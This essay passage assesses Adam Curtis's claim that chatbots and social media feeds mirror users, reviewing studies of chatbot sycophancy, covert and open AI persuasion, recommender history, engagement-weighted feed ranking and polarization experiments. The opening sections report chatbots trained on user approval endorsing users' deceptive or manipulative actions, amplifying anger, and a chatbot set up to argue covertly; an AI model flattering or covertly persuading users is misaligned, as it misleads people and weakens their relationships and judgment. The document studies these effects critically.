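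This is the nearest thing to Curtis's mirror that a company has described in its own product, in which users' approval went in and agreement came out. However, it didn't stabilise the way a thermostat does. A chatbot that fuels a user's anger works more like a microphone next to a loudspeaker, where the output feeds back in and gets amplified.

### What agreement does to people

Recent controlled experiments on sycophancy support part of Curtis's claim much better than ELIZA does. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) first compared eleven leading models with people. The models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than humans did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone.

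They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in all. In one, people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a sycophantic or non-sycophantic reply to it. In the other, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who got the sycophantic version were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted it more, rated its answers more highly and were more likely to say they would use it again.

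Since both groups got a responsive chatbot, attention alone can't explain the difference. Cheng and colleagues also found that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. This analysis was exploratory, so it suggests a mechanism but doesn't establish one. Curtis would recognise this kind of conversation, which gradually leaves out everyone but the user. Participants also rated the sycophantic advice more highly even though it made them less willing to put things right, which shows why training on approval is risky.

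The experiments measured people's intentions just after a conversation. They don't show that anyone lost a friend, or that agreement made people feel more secure in general.

Evidence on longer use is harder to interpret. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a four-week study of 981 people, who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured participants' loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

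People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and spent less time with others. But they chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led them to use it more. The results on the type of conversation are firmer because it was randomly assigned. Compared with open-ended conversations, personal ones slightly increased loneliness, though they tended to reduce dependence. If confiding in a machine reliably comforted people, the group assigned to do it should have ended up less lonely. The study had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether people would have been better off without one.

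### Chatbots that change minds

Unlike a mirror, a chatbot can persuade people of things they don't already believe. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave 3,160 people a chatbot that covertly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, the covert arguments had moved opinion by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved it by 21 points.

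The small covert effect is mildly reassuring to anyone who fears that chatbots will quietly change their users' views. The large open effect is harder to reconcile with Curtis's argument, because people often shifted towards the position of a chatbot that plainly disagreed with them. However, researchers had set up these chatbots to persuade, whereas a company that trains a chatbot on users' approval has a reason to make it agree with them. Whether a chatbot acts as a mirror therefore depends a good deal on what its makers reward in training. ELIZA had no such training and followed rules that fitted in a few pages.

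## Feeds that predict what users want

In Curtis's account, ELIZA leads to social media through intelligent agents, programs that predict what people will want. He returns to them after the Iraq War and introduces the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose Bayesian networks he presents as models of human behaviour. He also introduces the technologist Jaron Lanier, who warns that such models are only cartoon versions of people. Curtis then describes social media feeds that show users what pleases them and hide what they dislike.

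Pearl's son was Daniel Pearl, the American journalist whose kidnappers filmed his murder in 2002. His death is very sad, but the family connection has nothing to do with how feeds work.

### Where recommenders came from

Jaron Lanier gave his warning in the mid-1990s, well before the Iraq War. *Agents of Alienation* attacked the "intelligent agents" that companies such as Microsoft and Apple were then promoting. It wasn't aimed at Pearl. Lanier wrote that an agent's model of a user's interests would be a cartoon, and so "you will see a cartoon version of the world through the agent's eyes". In his example, an agent would file someone interested in Balinese ritual under travel and send them to a travel game show.

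Lanier worried more about what agents would do to the people using them. He argued that users who believe a program is clever make allowances for it and gradually narrow their tastes to the categories it can handle. Curtis saw such systems as reflecting users back to themselves, but Lanier feared that users would come to resemble the program's inaccurate picture of them.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of which facts bear on which others, with probabilities attached. A medical one might connect both a cold and lung disease to a cough. The cough raises the probability of lung disease, and learning that the patient has a cold lowers it again. Pearl developed the method in the 1980s for reasoning under any kind of uncertainty. Microsoft researchers did use it in the 1990s to guess what someone at a computer was trying to do, and their work led to the Office Assistant, the animated paperclip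 that offered help with letters. Others tried it for recommendations. But it was one method among several, and by the year the film came out, YouTube's engineers were describing a recommender that used deep neural networks.

Commercial recommenders owe more to collaborative filtering, a term that comes from Tapestry, a 1992 system for sorting email and other messages at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Two years later GroupLens applied the idea to the discussion boards of Usenet. Readers scored articles, and the software predicted each reader's opinion from those of people with similar past scores. At MIT, Pattie Maes and her students did the same for music, in a project that became the company Firefly. Maes told Edge, an online magazine, that Firefly helped people "in a personalized way" without pretending to be a character. She also debated Lanier, whose example of an agent in *My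 Problem with Agents* was a program that finds music for people.

ELIZA, by contrast, kept no lasting profile of anyone and never compared one user with another. Almost its only link with Firefly is that both came out of MIT. *Missed Madison*, a film blog's review, describes "only a few conceptual, historical, and technological steps" between ELIZA and social media bubbles, but it also treats ELIZA as a successor to Pearl's networks, which were developed about twenty years later. Curtis made a weaker claim to The Register, calling ELIZA "a very good early sharp image of what was coming". That comparison can be apt even if feeds didn't develop from ELIZA, as long as they do reflect people back to themselves.

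### How a feed ranks posts

Most large feeds follow roughly these steps:

1. The software gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from elsewhere.
2. A model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely the user is to respond to each post in various ways, such as liking it, replying or sharing it.
3. The software multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results.
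4. It sorts the posts by score, usually with extra rules, such as one that stops a single account from filling the screen.
5. It records what the user does, and those records become training data for later predictions.

The third step is a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of one response, and each w is the weight for that response. Companies call these responses engagement. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter was predicting ten kinds of engagement in April 2023, including whether a user would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes. The code that Twitter published that spring gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a predicted like, and gave a predicted complaint a large negative weight.

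In an invented example with three responses, a user can see either a column she agrees with or a post mocking the party she votes for.

| | Like | Reply | Share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 10 | 5 | |
| Column she agrees with | 20% | 1% | 3% | 0.45 |
| Post mocking her party | 2% | 8% | 4% | 1.02 |

She is ten times as likely to like the column as the mocking post, but the post ranks higher because she will probably want to answer back. The column scores 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.45, and the post scores 0.02 + 0.80 + 0.20 = 1.02. If she replies, the model gets further evidence that she responds to posts like this. If the company cut the weight of a reply from 10 to 1, the column would rank higher, by 0.36 to 0.30, even though nothing about the user had changed.

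### Liking, responding and believing

The film doesn't distinguish between what users like, what they respond to and what they already believe. In the example, the user likes the column and already believes what it says, but responds to the insult. A feed that worked like Curtis's mirror would show her the column, but an engagement feed with these weights shows her the insult, which reassures her very little.

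Milli and colleagues tested the difference on real feeds. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts those users followed. The users rated the tweets without knowing which were which. Tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely ratings usually vary), and more hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24. Among political tweets alone, the gap in anger was 0.75.

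Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological feed. For politics, then, the software was selecting what people responded to rather than what they wanted.

The researchers also built a third feed for each user from the tweets the user said they wanted. It was less angry, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with millions might do better. Still, this feed resembled Curtis's mirror more than the other two did.

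*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) found in an exploratory analysis of feeds on X (Twitter until 2023) that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones.

### What people see

Eli Pariser, a left-wing online campaigner, described the filter bubble in a 2011 book of that name. He had noticed conservative friends disappearing from his Facebook feed, apparently because he clicked on liberal links more often. He argued that everyone was alone in a bubble they hadn't chosen to enter, and couldn't tell what the software had left out. He thought a democracy needs citizens who share some facts and sometimes meet opinions they dislike.

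Early tests gave him modest support at best. *Characterizing Abhorrent, Misinformative, and Mistargeted Content on YouTube* (2021) summarises one study in which a film recommender exposed people to a slightly narrower range of content, and another that found no strong evidence of a bubble on Google News. Audits of YouTube have produced conflicting results. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems on users* (2024) describes one that found a filter bubble, especially for right-leaning users, and another, covering 800 political channels, in which the recommender favoured mainstream media over radical content.

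Facebook users see a lopsided selection, though ranking seems to be a minor cause. In 2015 Eytan Bakshy and two colleagues at Facebook reported that ranking reduced the opposing news conservatives saw by about 5% and liberals saw by about 8%, compared with what their friends had shared. By 2020, about half of what a typical American user saw came from like-minded sources and about 15% from opposing ones.

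X's algorithm can even show users more posts from the other political side. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) compared the two feeds that X offered in 2023. Conservative posts made up 5.4% of the political content in Democrats' chronological feeds and still only 9.3% in their algorithmic ones. The algorithm also showed both Democrats and everyone else more posts by activists on their own side.

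### What it does to them

Seeing mostly one side doesn't necessarily change people's political views. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. According to results published in 2023, these users spent less time on the platforms and saw different political content, but their attitudes and their hostility to the other party did not detectably change. A companion experiment cut the posts people saw from like-minded sources by about a third and also had no measurable effect on attitudes.

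Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a copy of YouTube and ran four experiments in which 8,883 people watched videos on gun control or the minimum wage. In three of the experiments, participants began with one video and then chose each next one from four recommendations, watching up to five videos. For some participants, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the last video, and for others the recommendations were split evenly between the two sides. The fourth experiment tested the idea of a "rabbit hole", in which recommendations grow steadily more extreme, by showing some people videos in such a sequence.

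The slanted recommendations changed what people watched and how long they stayed. They had no detectable effect on political attitudes, although the first video did influence moderates. Because each session lasted 15 to 30 minutes, the results cast doubt on claims of instant conversion but provide little evidence about the effects of watching every evening for a year.

The experiment on X ran longer and found a change in opinions. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithmic feed moved to the right on several issues. About 25% of them thought the criminal investigations into Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The group that switched was also 7.4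 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Their party loyalties and feelings about the other party didn't change.

This does not fit well with the idea that a feed mirrors its users, because their opinions changed. But Democrats' views hardly moved. The change came mainly from Republicans and independents, who were presumably more open to a conservative message.

Researchers can shift feelings towards opponents more easily by altering the tone of a feed. In the summer of 2024, Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people. A language model identified posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. Participants used X as normal for three days. For the next week, the extension pushed these posts down for some participants and added more of them for others.

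On a scale from 0 to 100 degrees, people who saw fewer such posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. These shifts are small, but the researchers calculate that American partisans took about three years to drift that far apart. Participants also reported more anger while scrolling when they saw more hostile posts and less when they saw fewer, though this difference had gone by the final survey. Most hadn't noticed any change to their feed.

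An expert commenting for Science Media Centre Spain thought this helped to explain the earlier null results, since changing the mix of opinions often has little effect, while changing the amount of hostility has more. If so, Pariser and Curtis may have focused on the wrong problem, because a feed can make people dislike their opponents by showing them plenty of those opponents' worst behavior.

### What short experiments miss

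A defender of Curtis can reply that a few weeks is too short, and that the damage is to society as a whole. Giving one person a chronological feed doesn't change what everyone else posts. Milli and colleagues point out that people may learn to write what the algorithm promotes, and their posts then turn up in chronological feeds too. A comparison between the two feeds would miss that effect.

The X experiment provides some direct evidence for this reply. Turning the algorithm on changed opinions, but turning it off for people who already used it did not change them back. Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason, which is that the algorithm had introduced new users to conservative activists, whom they then chose to follow. Afterwards, even their chronological feeds contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched to the algorithm.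 This might also explain why the Meta experiment showed no effect, since its participants had spent years following accounts under the old algorithm. However, the two groups on X had chosen different feeds before the experiment and may have differed in other ways.

The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't prove much on its own. A slow effect could reassure people, enrage them or cancel itself out, and Curtis's argument holds only if it reassures them.

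### Anger at Trump

Curtis says that liberals who attacked Trump online in 2016 reached only people who agreed with them, while the platforms profited. There is no good measurement of how far those posts spread. The Facebook figures suggest that most of their readers were on the same side, but "only" is too strong. A ranking system that rewards replies may spread a post further when Trump supporters reply angrily. Twitter's engagement-based feed showed users more attacks on their own side than did the feed Milli and colleagues built from what users said they wanted.

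The claim about profit is broadly true. Platforms sell advertising, so they benefit when people stay longer, and the algorithmic feed on X did increase use. It is less clear whether political anger is especially profitable. When Piccardi and colleagues pushed nearly all the hostile posts out of sight for one group, the group's time on X and rate of liking and sharing posts did not change significantly. Twitter, where Trump did most of his posting, lost $457 million in 2016. Facebook made about $10 billion, but from personal posts such as baby photographs as well as from politics.

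### Who sets the weights

Curtis has a stronger case when he says that a few corporations decide, out of sight, what people see. In the invented example, changing one number reversed the order of the posts, and the user had no way of knowing. Real companies make such changes. From 2017 Facebook gave an angry-face reaction five times the weight of a like, and it cut that weight to zero in 2020. The public learned of this in 2021, after a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal documents.

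Gauthier and colleagues report that X's algorithm also made posts from news organisations 58% less likely to appear than in the chronological feed, and posts from political activists 27% more likely. Their experiment can't show whether anyone intended this. An earlier study had found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company. A company can have this much influence over what people read without having decided how to use it. That possibility fits Curtis's picture of a system that nobody quite runs better than it fits Gibson's scheming corporations.

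The law has made some of this less secret, at least in Europe. The EU's Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main factors in their recommendations, why some count for more than others, and how users can change them. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. These larger platforms must also assess the risks their systems pose to elections and public debate, pay for a yearly independent audit, and give approved researchers access to data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly for obstructing researchers.

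The act doesn't require companies to publish the weights themselves, but it moves slightly towards letting users see and edit the profile that a program keeps of them, as Lanier wanted in the 1990s. Lanier wrote that anyone who did so would have "murdered the agent by exposing its murky guts to sunlight".

Few people may bother to switch to a chronological feed. X already offered one in 2023, yet 76% of the participants in the study by Gauthier and colleagues were using the default algorithmic feed. For those who had been using the algorithmic feed, seven weeks without it did not change their opinions.
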